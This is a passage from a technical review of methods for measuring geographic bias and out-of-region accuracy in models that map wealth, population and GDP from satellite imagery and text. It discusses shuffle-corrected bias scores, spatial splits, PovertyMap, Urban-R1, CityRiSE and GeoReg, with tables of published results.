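6. Average each score over all the neighbourhoods.

The marked score does not depend on borders, so it can detect a cluster that spans two countries. An estimate that is far too high counts the same as one that is far too low. Because *J* is high for any unlikely pattern, unusually evenly spaced errors would also raise it.

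Wu and colleagues found that adding coordinates to image models usually made them more accurate but also increased their bias scores. The increase was smaller on data sampled evenly from the whole globe. On asset wealth from DHS surveys, adding coordinates raised the best R² from 0.40 to 0.70. They published bias scores only for population density, forest cover, night-time light and elevation, not for wealth.

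### The shuffle correction

The marked score is seriously flawed because it depends on how often a model is wrong as well as where. If a model is wrong everywhere, all the test places have a value of −1 and the background points have 0. Test places are usually clustered, since people take photographs in towns and along roads. The −1s are then clustered too, and *J* is high even though the model is no worse in one place than another. If good and bad results are mixed at random in about equal numbers, neighbouring 1s and −1s largely cancel out and *J* is low.

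The main text of Wu and colleagues' paper defines the marked score as the difference from randomly placed errors, but the step-by-step procedure in the appendix leaves out the subtraction.

Wongso and colleagues put it back in 2026. They shuffle the good and bad results among all the test places, calculate the score again and subtract it:

$$S_\Delta=S(\text{results in place})-S(\text{results shuffled})$$

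Shuffling keeps the number of errors the same but removes any pattern in their locations. The corrected score is therefore about zero for a model whose errors are randomly placed, whether it is wrong 10% or 90% of the time.

The correction changes the scores substantially. These are scores for *TorchSpatial*'s own models on everyday photographs (YFCC) and photographs of plants and animals (iNat2018). The shuffled score is the difference between the other two.

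| Test | Accuracy | Original score | Shuffled score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, image | 50.1% | 8.8 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| YFCC, coordinates only | 12.1% | 327 | 318 | 9.4 |
| iNat2018, image | 60.2% | 30.1 | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| iNat2018, image and location | 73.5% | 69.8 | 41.4 | 28.4 |

On YFCC, the original bias score of the model that uses only coordinates was 37 times that of the image model, but its corrected score was only 1.6 times as high. On iNat2018, adding location more than doubled the original score but raised the corrected score by only about a fifth. Much of the bias that location seemed to add came from higher accuracy, which moved the model further from an even mix of good and bad results.

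Because the shuffle covers the whole dataset, the corrected score also reflects differences between continents. If a model is always right in Europe and always wrong in Africa, shuffling mixes the results, so *J* falls and the difference between its original and shuffled values is large.

Wongso and colleagues used a single shuffle for all models. Shuffling many times would show how much the score varies by chance. They also warn against reading much into the scores of models that do little better than guessing, because nearly all of those models' answers are errors.

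### Spatial relative entropy

*GeoBS*, a later set of measures, asks whether a model's performance differs between parts of the same neighbourhood. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBS*, calculate it in these steps:

1. Take all test places within a set radius of a central point.
2. Calculate the shares of good and bad results among them.
3. Divide the neighbourhood into patches, which can be squares of a grid, concentric rings or sectors like slices of a pie.
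4. Calculate the shares of good and bad results in each patch.
5. Measure how far each patch differs from the neighbourhood, and average over the patches, weighted by the number of places in each.
6. Average over all neighbourhoods, again weighted by the number of places.

The formula for one neighbourhood is

$$\gamma=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\sum_b h(b)\,\log\frac{h(b)}{h_k(b)}$$

where *n* is the number of places in the neighbourhood and *n*<sub>k</sub> the number in patch *k*. *h*(*b*) is the share of results of type *b* (good or bad) in the neighbourhood, and *h*<sub>k</sub>(*b*) is the share in the patch. The inner sum is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is zero if the patch has the same shares as the whole.

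Suppose half the results in a neighbourhood are bad, and the neighbourhood is divided into two equal patches. If the bad results are spread evenly between the patches, the score is 0. If 80% of the results in one patch are bad and 20% in the other, each patch contributes 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 before weighting, so the score is 0.22.

The shape of the patches determines which biases the score can detect. If a model does well in a city centre and badly in the suburbs all around it, its performance will differ between rings but not between sectors. The reverse is true if it does well in the east of the city and badly in the west.

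Wang and colleagues tested five models that estimate population density from satellite images, four of which also use coordinates. Lower scores mean less bias.

| Model | R² | Self-information | Grid | Rings | Sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.38 | 4.26 | 5.58 | 28.75 | 22.44 |
| RBF | 0.25 | 3.97 | 0.47 | 22.33 | 18.29 |
| Space2Vec | 0.57 | 3.04 | 1.65 | 33.53 | 22.24 |
| NeRF | 0.60 | 3.38 | 18.71 | 26.86 | 16.47 |
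| Sphere2Vec | 0.63 | 2.82 | 4.57 | 25.91 | 14.86 |

RBF, the least accurate model, has the lowest bias on the grid and ring measures, while Sphere2Vec, the most accurate, has the lowest on the self-information and sector measures. An older measure, which repeatedly divides the map at random and averages the differences in performance, gives all five models similar scores, between 20 and 23 out of 100. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a researcher names RBF or Sphere2Vec as the fairest model.

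The score also depends on the settings. For one model that classifies land use, the grid score was 20.26 with squares about 32 km wide and 6.98 with squares about 160 km wide. Some of this difference is probably chance, because a small square contains few places and its shares can easily differ from those of the neighbourhood. Subtracting a shuffled score removes that part, and Wongso and colleagues do so for this measure too. They also corrected three errors in the published *GeoBS* code for relative entropy, including which places it assigned to a neighbourhood, so the scores in the table may not be reliable.

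For estimates of poverty or GDP, relative entropy has two larger weaknesses. First, it compares places only within a neighbourhood, which had a radius of about 1,270 km in the population test. If a model is equally bad all over Africa and equally good all over Europe, nearly every neighbourhood will look fair. Second, Wang and colleagues leave out neighbourhoods where all the results are good or all are bad, because the calculation can break down there, so the score excludes any region where a model fails completely.

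Like self-information, the measure reduces each estimate to good or bad. *GeoBS* counts an estimate as bad if its error is larger than the variance of all the errors. Variance is in squared units, so measuring population in thousands instead of individuals could change which estimates count as bad.

### What a claim of reduced bias requires

The measures a study needs depend on which kind of bias it claims to have reduced.

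| Claim | Measures, before and after |
|---|---|
| Smaller accuracy gap | Size of error and R² in every region, including the worst |
| Less directional error | Average signed error in every region, in the indicator's own units, and the slope |
| Better ordering within regions | ρ within every region |
| Less clustering of errors | Shuffle-corrected score at several radii, with overall accuracy |
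| Less stereotyping of residents | Correlation with living standards, spread of ratings and answer rate, each separately |

Pooled ρ, which *Urban-R1* uses as its measure of geographic bias, is not enough to support any of these claims. It can rise because a model has learned to distinguish rich countries from poor ones, even if its estimates within those countries have not improved.

The biggest gap in the published evidence concerns directional error. WorldBench and CityLens don't report the average over- or underestimate for each region, although their data would be enough to calculate it.

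Researchers also need to choose the regions before they see the errors, and to check whether the result holds under another reasonable division of the map. Both models should estimate the same places, because comparing their errors place by place is usually much less noisy than comparing two separate samples. The margin of error should include uncertainty in the ground truth. *B-Fair* warns that fairness audits can give false confidence when they treat uncertain population figures as exact, and those figures are often least certain in the regions where reduced bias is claimed.

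## Tests on regions left out of training

A model's score also depends on which places researchers set aside for testing. Estimates are most useful where there is no survey or census, but the usual test scatters its test places among the training places, so a model scores higher than it would in a country with no data. Holding back whole cities or countries is a harder test. Some scores barely change under it while others collapse completely, and not all of the difference comes from the regions being new to the model.

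### Why a random split flatters a model

In a random split, researchers pick the test places at random from the whole dataset. Neighbouring villages tend to have similar wealth because they share roads, soil and markets. In the African survey data behind *WILDS*, the closer together two villages are, the more similar their wealth. With a random split, most test villages therefore have a very similar labelled neighbour in the training data. This is a form of spatial leakage, because the model can score well by memorising the neighbours. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) explains that such a score overstates how well the model would do in regions that the training data barely covers.

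Satellite images of nearby places can be partial copies of each other. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) estimates wealth in Africa from images 6.72 km across. If one village lies 2 km due east of another, their images share 70% of their land.

Text prompts have a similar weakness, because GeoLLM's prompts for neighbouring villages share many place names. A fine-tuned model could learn that prompts mentioning Kaura, Kaduna have answers of about 2 without learning what makes a place poor. Near-copies are also why averaging the five nearest training examples did fairly well in GeoLLM's random split. In a country with no survey, all five would come from other countries.

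The size of the effect varies. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023), a review, cites work in which random splits gave results up to 40% more optimistic than splits that keep training and test places apart. The difference was much smaller in Sri Lanka, where Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used phone records and satellite data to find the poorest quarter of the country's 13,985 smallest administrative units. Their model found 87.0% of those units with a random split and 82.9% when the researchers held back whole districts. Even 82.9% may be slightly too high, because adjacent districts resemble each other and can share phone towers.

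A random split can be the right choice when the places that need estimates have surveyed neighbours, as when a government has surveyed a random sample of villages and wants estimates for the villages in between. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reproduces a simulation of this situation, in which keeping training and test places apart made the error look far larger than it was. A useful check from the same paper is to compare how far test places are from the nearest training place with how far the places that need estimates are from the nearest labelled place. If the first distance is much shorter, the test is too easy. When it isn't clear how people will use a map, researchers can report scores from both random and spatially separated splits as bounds on its accuracy, as *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation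 in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) does.

### Ways to divide the map

| What researchers hold back | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random places | Filling gaps between surveyed places |
| Squares of a grid | Estimating places some distance from any survey |
| Districts or provinces | Covering unsurveyed parts of a surveyed country |
| Cities | Moving to a new city, perhaps in a familiar country |
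| Surveys | Estimating the results of a new survey, perhaps in a familiar country |
| Countries | Estimating for a country with no survey |

For a grid split, researchers can divide the map like a chessboard, train on the black squares and test on the white ones. *A Proxy Consistency Loss for Grounded Fusion* (2026) does this for air quality, and also shifts and swaps the squares to check how much the result depends on their placement. The difficulty of the test depends on the size of the squares, and a test place just inside a white square is still close to training places in the neighbouring black one.

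Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues kept test images from overlapping training images by grouping together villages less than 9.5 km apart, the diagonal of one image. In Burundi this joined nearly every village into a single group, so they cut large groups into smaller ones and deleted villages near the cuts until no two groups were within 9.5 km of each other. This left 67,829 places, and the model still reached an R² of 0.75. However, the researchers spread each country's groups over all five parts of the data, so this score is for new areas of countries that were also in the training data.

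Holding out larger regions usually makes the test harder and its results more uneven. When Algama and colleagues held out one Sri Lankan province at a time, their model found between 46% and 94% of the poorest quarter, depending on the province.

The choice of split can also determine whether a method seems to work. Adding coordinates greatly improved Wu and colleagues' estimates of asset wealth, but their split puts villages from every country in both the training and the test data. When Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, tested a model on countries left out of training, adding coordinates changed the overall correlation from 0.78 to 0.77. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that coordinates help mainly by letting a model match test villages to nearby training villages.

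### PovertyMap

Crasto's test countries come from PovertyMap, a part of *WILDS* that has been the standard test of this kind since 2020. It uses the satellite images and wealth data that Yeh and colleagues gathered for 23 African countries. The researchers divided the countries at random in five different ways. Each time, they used:

- about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries to train the model
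- about 4,000 images from four or five other countries to decide when to stop training
- about 4,000 images from another four or five countries as the unseen test
- about 1,000 further images from the training countries as the seen test

The score is the Pearson correlation, r, between estimated and true wealth, averaged over the five divisions. The main measure is the worst-group score, the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

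In the control experiment, the researchers trained a model on the same number of images, drawn from all 23 countries, and tested it on other villages in the "unseen" countries.

| Places | Seen countries | Unseen countries | Unseen countries, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Worst group | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

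The worst-group score falls by 0.12 in unseen countries, compared with 0.04 for the overall score. An r of 0.46 means the estimates explain only about a fifth of the variation in wealth among rural places, where aid agencies most need them.

With local examples, the model did as well in the "unseen" countries as anywhere else. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of seen and unseen countries, because the model is tested on the same countries with and without local examples.

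A weakness of this control is that *WILDS* splits villages within a country at random, so some training and test images may show partly the same land. Some of the advantage of local examples may therefore come from near-copies and not from learning what wealth looks like in that country. *WILDS* accepts this overlap, arguing that memorizing becomes a sensible strategy as more of the map is labeled. Yeh and colleagues had made sure that training and test images from the same country never overlapped, and *WILDS* cites this difference as a reason it found a much larger drop than they did.

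These results come from a small image network in 2020, but progress since then has been slow. Crasto compared nine training methods in 2025. Ordinary training again had a worst-group score of 0.45. The best method reached 0.51 (standard error 0.04), which is below the 0.60 that ordinary training reached in the control.

### Holding back surveys

Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, divided their data by survey. Their 37 DHS surveys came from 25 African countries, took place between 2017 and 2023 and covered about 16,600 clusters. Their models received 64 numbers summarizing satellite data for each place. The researchers sorted the surveys into five groups, trained on three, used one to choose the best version of the model and tested on the last, rotating until they had tested on all five.

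The simplest model had an R² of 0.546. The best one, which also took nearby settlements into account, reached 0.569. The difference is not a clear improvement, because R² typically varied by about 0.05 between the five groups.

The aim was to test how well the models generalize to "unseen national contexts", but eight countries have surveys in more than one group. For example, the model that estimated wealth in Kenya's 2022 survey had trained on Kenya's 2020 survey. In all, 15 of the 37 surveys were tested on a model that had trained on another survey of the same country. The scores therefore combine two tests, updating an old survey and estimating wealth in a new country. Both are useful, but the second is probably harder, and separate scores for the other 22 surveys would show by how much.

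### Urban-R1

The fine-tuned vision-language models in Urban-R1 received a satellite image, coordinates, an address and the names of nearby places. Wang and colleagues divided the world into seen and unseen regions, trained the models on part of the data from the seen regions, and tested them on both.

| Indicator | Training examples | Test cases, seen regions | Test cases, unseen regions |
|---|---|---|---|
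| GDP | 1,270 | 507 | 284 |
| Population | 1,261 | 502 | 284 |
| Carbon emissions | 1,235 | 501 | 284 |
| Poverty | 1,234 | 502 | 231 |
| House price | 1,000 | 388 | 226 |

The study was mainly a test of a model trained by reinforcement learning, which did best on every indicator, but it also included models without such task training. These are their ρ values, with seen regions first and unseen regions second:

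| Indicator | GPT-4o, zero-shot | InternVL2.5-4B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.765 → 0.734 | 0.800 → 0.028 | 0.785 → 0.738 |
| Population | 0.836 → 0.899 | 0.824 → 0.382 | 0.805 → 0.840 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.749 → 0.728 | 0.812 → 0.448 | 0.714 → 0.691 |
| Poverty | 0.701 → 0.630 | 0.823 → 0.489 | 0.772 → 0.808 |
| House price | −0.046 → −0.009 | 0.553 → 0.317 | 0.527 → 0.363 |

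GPT-4o had no training on the task, so its scores are a check on whether the unseen regions were harder to rank. Its scores changed little, so those regions were not much harder.

The fine-tuned InternVL then lost nearly all its ability to rank regions by GDP. The fine-tuned Qwen's GDP score fell by 0.047, which could be due to chance with 284 regions and is only slightly more than GPT-4o's drop. Qwen's scores for population and poverty rose, and only its score for house prices fell substantially.

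Wang and colleagues attribute overfitting to the seen regions to supervised fine-tuning. That fits InternVL, but Qwen learned from the same examples by the same general method and mostly kept its accuracy. The models differ in size, original training and fine-tuning software, and any of these could have contributed to the different results. A ρ of 0.028 is also strangely low for a model that can read the address. InternVL2.5-8B, a larger version without fine-tuning, had a ρ of 0.717 for GDP in the seen regions. Either fine-tuning destroyed much of what the smaller model knew, or something went wrong in that run. Repeating the fine-tuning a few times would help distinguish these explanations.

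The study reports only ρ for unseen regions, which doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low. Its house prices come from only three cities, so they are weak evidence about other cities.

### CityRiSE

CityRiSE uses the satellite and street images of the CityLens benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained models on 10 of its 17 cities and held back the other seven, with cities from the Global North and South in both groups. The models rate each region from 1 to 10. The scores are R² values, again with seen cities first:

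| Model | GDP | Population |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the 10 cities* | | |
| Regression on visible street features | 0.329 → −1.046 | 0.268 → 0.091 |
| UrbanCLIP | 0.176 → −0.595 | 0.015 → 0.161 |
| UrbanVLP | 0.609 → −0.279 | 0.500 → 0.146 |
| UrbanMLLM | 0.691 → 0.182 | 0.574 → 0.274 |
| UI-CoT | 0.546 → −0.419 | 0.499 → −0.055 |
| *Zero-shot* | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.280 → −0.143 | −0.330 → −0.209 |
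| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.752 → 0.114 | −0.944 → −0.405 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.323 → 0.444 | −0.222 → −0.183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.825 → −0.260 | −0.918 → −0.529 |

UrbanCLIP and UrbanVLP are the contrastive models described earlier. UrbanMLLM and UI-CoT are vision-language models trained with supervised fine-tuning. UI-CoT's training also included written reasoning steps.

All five trained models did worse on GDP in the new cities, and only UrbanMLLM still did better than guessing the average. UrbanMLLM's score fell from 0.534 to −0.946 for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, but rose from −0.005 to 0.329 for mental health.

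CityRiSE tests house prices only as an indicator left out of training, and only in cities that the models had trained on, so it provides no evidence on house prices in new cities. UrbanMLLM had an R² of −0.209 on this test and UI-CoT had −0.105, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.111 without any such training.

All four zero-shot models scored higher in the held-out cities on both indicators. They had no task training on any city, so the held-out cities may have been easier, but R² also depends on whether a model's ratings happen to be at the right level. A zero-shot model that usually answers 4 will do better where the true average is near 4. Liu and colleagues explain GPT-4.1 mini's good score on public transport in the held-out cities this way, since its cautious answers happened to fit there. Zero-shot R² is therefore a poor measure of how difficult the cities are, and the ρ values in Urban-R1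 are a better one.

### When the true values vary less

If GDP varies less in the held-out cities, R² will fall there even if the models' errors stay the same size.

Liu and colleagues include a row of random guesses, which makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. For guesses *g* that have nothing to do with the true values *y*, the expected score is

$$R^2=-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)+(\bar{g}-\bar{y})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

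The score is lower if the true values vary little or if their average is far from that of the guesses. For GDP, random guessing scored −1.293 in the seen cities and −2.742 in the held-out ones. For population, it scored −1.220 and −0.874. If the true values average about the middle of the scale in both groups, GDP varies less than half as much in the held-out cities as in the seen ones, while population varies more.

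Under that assumption, one can calculate what R² each model would have had in the held-out cities if its errors had not grown:

| Model and indicator | Seen cities | Held-out cities, same errors | Held-out cities, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanVLP, GDP | 0.609 | 0.17 | −0.279 |
| UrbanMLLM, GDP | 0.691 | 0.34 | 0.182 |
| UrbanVLP, population | 0.500 | 0.64 | 0.146 |
| UrbanMLLM, population | 0.574 | 0.69 | 0.274 |

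About half of UrbanVLP's fall on GDP and two thirds of UrbanMLLM's may thus not be due to larger errors. On population, however, the published fall understates how much worse the estimates became. These figures are rough. If GDP in the held-out cities is far from the middle of the scale, it varies more than the calculation assumes, and larger errors explain more of the fall. Either way, both models got worse in new cities, but the drop from 0.609 to −0.279 overstates the decline.

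### What "unseen" leaves out

In these studies, a region is unseen if it was absent from the training data for the task, but the underlying language model's pretraining data may still have included a great deal about it. Urban-R1's prompts include the address, so a model can use what it learned about the region in pretraining. In one example from the unseen test set, the reinforcement-trained model estimated the population of a Canadian region partly by citing a population density for the town of Spruce Grove, although population density is not among the types of information in the prompt.

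It is fair to test a model on regions described in its pretraining text, since a model in real use would also have been pretrained on text about many of the places it has to estimate. But a good score for a well-documented Canadian town is little evidence that the model can make good estimates for a district in Chad that hardly anyone has described online. The problem is more serious if the pretraining text includes the statistic used as ground truth, because the test then measures recall.

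Pretraining on images matters less. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues first trained their network on satellite images of about 300,000 places across Africa, without any wealth data. Satellites photograph every country, so a model could also be pretrained on images of a country that has never had a survey. Pretraining becomes a problem if it includes wealth data from the test regions. Algama and colleagues warn that they can't rule out that their own image network learned from the correct answers for districts they later used as tests.

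None of these splits tests whether a model trained on rich places works in poor ones. *WILDS* assigned its countries at random, and CityRiSE deliberately put cities from the Global North and South in both the training and test sets. This is a reasonable way to make the two sets comparable, but real gaps in the data are not random. Countries often lack surveys because they are poor or at war. A model trained mostly on richer places would probably do worse in poor ones than the models did in these tests, partly because its estimates would be pulled towards a richer average.

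Results can also be misleading when few places are held out. CityRiSE tests on hundreds of pictures from only seven new cities, so two unusual cities could change the result. In PovertyMap, the worst-group score in unseen countries had a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five data splits, partly because some groups of countries are harder than others.

### A cleaner test

Suppose researchers want to know how well a fine-tuned vision-language model would estimate wealth in Malawi if the country had no survey. Malawi is a good test case because its census has precise locations. They could proceed as follows:

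1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on other countries, leaving out any place whose image overlaps one of the Malawian test images.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same number of examples, but with some from Malawi, all of them far enough from the test villages that no images overlap.
3. Test both copies, and the original model without fine-tuning, on the same Malawian villages.
4. Repeat the test without the address and place names, to see how much of the score depends on what the model has read.
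5. Repeat everything for other countries, including once with only the richer countries in the training data.

The difference between the two copies shows how much worse the model does without local labels, since the comparison rules out difficulty and near-duplicate examples as explanations. The difference between the first copy and the original model shows whether training on other countries helps or harms performance. It may have harmed InternVL's. Results for each country should include directional error as well as ρ, and show how much the true values vary. Using ground truth collected after the model's training cutoff would also rule out recall.

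The *WILDS* control comes closest to this, but it allows overlapping images and predates vision-language models. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Manvi and colleagues paid $33 in 2023 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 10,000 text prompts. At that price, training both copies for each of PovertyMap's 23 countries would cost about $1,500, though prompts with images would cost more.

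## Training data, robust objectives and small numbers of local labels

Local labels restore most of the accuracy that a model loses in a new country, but the countries that most need estimates have few labels or none. Some researchers have tried to do without local labels by training on foreign regions that resemble the target, or by changing the training objective. Others have tried to supplement three to five local labels with a language model's general knowledge.

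### Choosing training regions by similarity

If a country has no wealth survey, a model has to learn from other countries' surveys. The nearest countries may not be the best source, because a port city may have more in common with a port on another continent than with a desert town 300 km away. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) proposes GeoSpOT, a distance between regions that accounts for both where places are and what they look like.

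GeoSpOT uses optimal transport, which measures how different two collections are by finding the smallest average change that turns one into the other. Suppose three villages in one country are 10%, 50% and 90% built-up, while three villages in another country are all 50% built-up. Both countries average 50%, but matching the villages means moving the first by 40 points, the second by 0 and the third by 40, so the distance between the countries is the average move, about 27 points.

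With real data, the cost of pairing place *a* with place *b* combines two distances:

$$c(a,b)=\lambda\,d_{\text{image}}(a,b)^p+(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{location}}(a,b)^p$$

The first distance compares the features that an image network extracts from the two pictures. The second is either the distance in kilometres or a comparison of location features, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from coordinates. The weight λ sets the balance between the two distances, and *p* is a fixed exponent. GeoSpOT is the lowest average cost over all ways of pairing the two countries' places.

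To see whether this distance predicts failure, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on each country and tested it on the others. The transfer loss is the percentage drop in accuracy compared with a model trained on the target country, so a fall from 50% to 40% is a loss of 20%. The table shows how strongly each distance correlated with this loss (ρ, ignoring the sign).

| Distance between countries | Flickr photos | Flickr captions | Satellite images of land use | Photos of objects |
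|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Location features (GeoCLIP) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image or text features with GeoCLIP | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Distance in kilometres predicted the loss poorly, especially on satellite images. The GeoCLIP distance in the third row is probably the most useful, because it needs only coordinates and researchers can calculate it before collecting any data in the target country. GeoCLIP's training on Flickr photos may help it on the Flickr tests, but it also did best on satellite images. However, no distance explained more than 56% of the variation in the loss on any test, and for photos of objects the best explained 19%.

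Zhang and colleagues then used the distance to choose training countries with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with an empty pool.
2. Add the country that brings the pool as a whole closest to the target.
3. Repeat until the pool has the desired number of countries.
4. Draw the same number of training examples from each, up to a fixed total such as 2,000.

Because step 2 evaluates the whole pool, the algorithm can pick a country that isn't especially close to the target but adds something the others lack. For Brazil, it picked Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal.

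On Flickr photos from China, Brazil and the United States, training on countries chosen this way always gave better accuracy than training on countries chosen at random. It did not always beat spreading the 2,000 examples over all available countries. For China, the best version of the method did so with two or five training countries, but not with one. Going from one to five countries helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States, whose closest match by every distance was Canada. The best distance also varied. Someone with no labels in the target country couldn't check which distance or number of countries works best, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller than those of the best version.

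These were all tests of image and text classification. Nobody has shown that GeoSpOT helps with wealth, population or GDP, and it may help less there because its distance uses images and locations but not labels. If neighbourhoods in two countries look alike but one country's are much poorer, their images will be close together and the model will still be wrong. Location features might pick up some of that difference, but the classification tests can't measure how much.

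### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training examples, so a model can do well by getting the largest group right. Worst-group training minimizes the error of whichever group has the largest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *g* for a group with *n*<sub>g</sub> examples, and ℓ for the error of the estimate *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) against the true value *y*<sub>i</sub>. If 70% of the examples are from towns and the rest are from the countryside, a model with an average error of 1 in towns and 4 in the countryside is better under the ordinary training objective than a model with an error of 3 in both, because its overall average error is lower (1.9 against 3). The second model is better under the worst-group objective because its largest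 group error is lower (3 against 4).

Worst-group training did not seem to help on PovertyMap's unseen countries. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, by Crasto and Esther Rolf, gives a worst-group correlation of 0.41 for GroupDRO, the standard version of worst-group training, against 0.45 for ordinary training. The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.04, so the small drop could be noise. Two methods that push a model towards features that work the same way in every group scored 0.41 and 0.39.

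The method did help with classifying land use in satellite images, where the groups are continents. Accuracy on the worst continent rose from 47.6% to 50.0%, although average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.0%. Africa supplies only 2% of the training images in that dataset, so the method can give more weight to an underrepresented group. In PovertyMap the groups are urban and rural. Correlations are lower for rural places, but these already make up 66% of the training data, so giving them more weight can't add much. The groups also aren't defined by country, so performing equally well on urban and rural places in training gives a model no particular protection against errors in a new country.

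### Latent domain modelling

Crasto and Rolf got much better results by giving the model each place's coordinates. Their idea is that places belong to groups by degree, and that a model can learn this from location better than from a label such as "urban". For wealth, the most accurate version works as follows:

1. An image network turns the satellite image into a list of features.
2. GeoCLIP and a small additional network turn the coordinates into a list of location features.
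3. The location features rescale and shift each image feature. If *g*<sub>k</sub> is an image feature, the model uses γ<sub>k</sub>*g*<sub>k</sub> + β<sub>k</sub>, where γ<sub>k</sub> and β<sub>k</sub> depend on the location.
4. The model estimates wealth from the adjusted features.
5. During training only, a second output has to guess from the location features whether the place is urban or rural. The model minimizes the error in wealth plus 0.2 times the error of this guess.

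Because of step 3, a metal roof, for instance, could count strongly towards wealth in one region and barely at all in another.

| Method | Correlation, all places | Correlation, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Worst-group training | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Simple encoding of coordinates, added to the image features | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Urban or rural label rescales the image features | 0.80 | 0.43 |
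| GeoCLIP features rescale the image features | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The same, with the urban–rural guess | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The last two rows are equal, so the urban–rural guess added nothing to the best result on wealth, though it helped more on some of the other datasets. The gain on wealth came from the location and the way the model used it. All four ways of encoding coordinates that Crasto and Rolf tried gave worst-group scores of 0.52 to 0.57 when used to rescale the image features, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. One of the four was trained from scratch, without any Flickr photos, and reached 0.56, so GeoCLIP's earlier training can't be the main reason for the gain.

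This is the most encouraging result on unseen countries in this field. In the *WILDS* control, ordinary training with local examples reached 0.60, so location information recovered most of the gain from local labels. The result also qualifies Crasto's earlier finding that coordinates did not improve the overall correlation. However, PovertyMap's unseen countries are chosen at random, and most of them probably border a country in the training data, so a model can apply what it learned just across the border. It would have less nearby data to use in a large area without surveys.

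### Five labels can point the wrong way

With only a handful of labels, chance patterns look like real ones. In Malawi, for example, *GeoSEE* (Han, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.86 across districts between night-time light brightness and the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. When the researchers fitted a straight line to five labelled districts, the average correlation over three random draws fell to about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

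A straight line fitted to a single feature can only rank places in the order of that feature or in reverse. Scores like these would result if brighter districts had more graduates in two draws and fewer in the third. Anyone who knows what night lights are would have rejected the line from the third draw. A language model can supply that kind of knowledge, and *GeoReg* (Ahn, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a method around it.

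### GeoReg

GeoReg starts with 26 features for each district or province. They include its area, the brightness of its lights, its distance from the nearest airport and port, the shares of land under buildings, roads, trees or crops, and the same kinds of information for neighbouring regions. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each feature, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives a definition of the feature, a definition of the indicator and the name of the country. It has to reason step by step and then classify the relation as positive, negative or absent.
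2. The researchers repeat the question five times. Three or more votes for "positive" or "negative" settle the matter. If two votes say positive, two negative and one absent, the relation counts as mixed. In all other cases they drop the feature.
3. GPT-3.5 suggests combinations of features within each category. The researchers keep the top quarter and add logarithms, square roots and exponentials of the features.
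4. They fit a linear regression to the few labelled regions, with a limit on each weight, and average the estimates of five such models.

The limits in step 4 are simple. In the regression

$$\hat{y}=k+\sum_j\beta_j x_j$$

the weight β<sub>j</sub> can't be negative if GPT-3.5 classified feature *j* as positive, and can't be positive if it classified the feature as negative. Mixed features can have either sign. If the labelled provinces happen to include a brightly lit industrial one with few residents, an ordinary regression may conclude that light means fewer people. GeoReg can at most reduce the weight on light to about zero. The language model never estimates the indicator itself, and the sizes of the weights come from the labels.

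Ahn and colleagues tested GeoReg on 229 districts in South Korea, 65 provinces in Vietnam and 25 provinces in Cambodia, with three labels and with five. They averaged the two sets of results, so we can't tell how much the two extra labels helped. The table gives the Pearson correlations. The "Examples in prompt" column gives the results for GPT-3.5 when it received the features and the labelled regions as text and estimated the indicator directly.

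| Country and indicator | GeoReg | Examples in prompt | Night lights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, GDP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| South Korea, population | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| South Korea, share with a degree | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Vietnam, GDP | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Vietnam, population | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Vietnam, share with a degree | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| Cambodia, population | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
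| Cambodia, share with a degree | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

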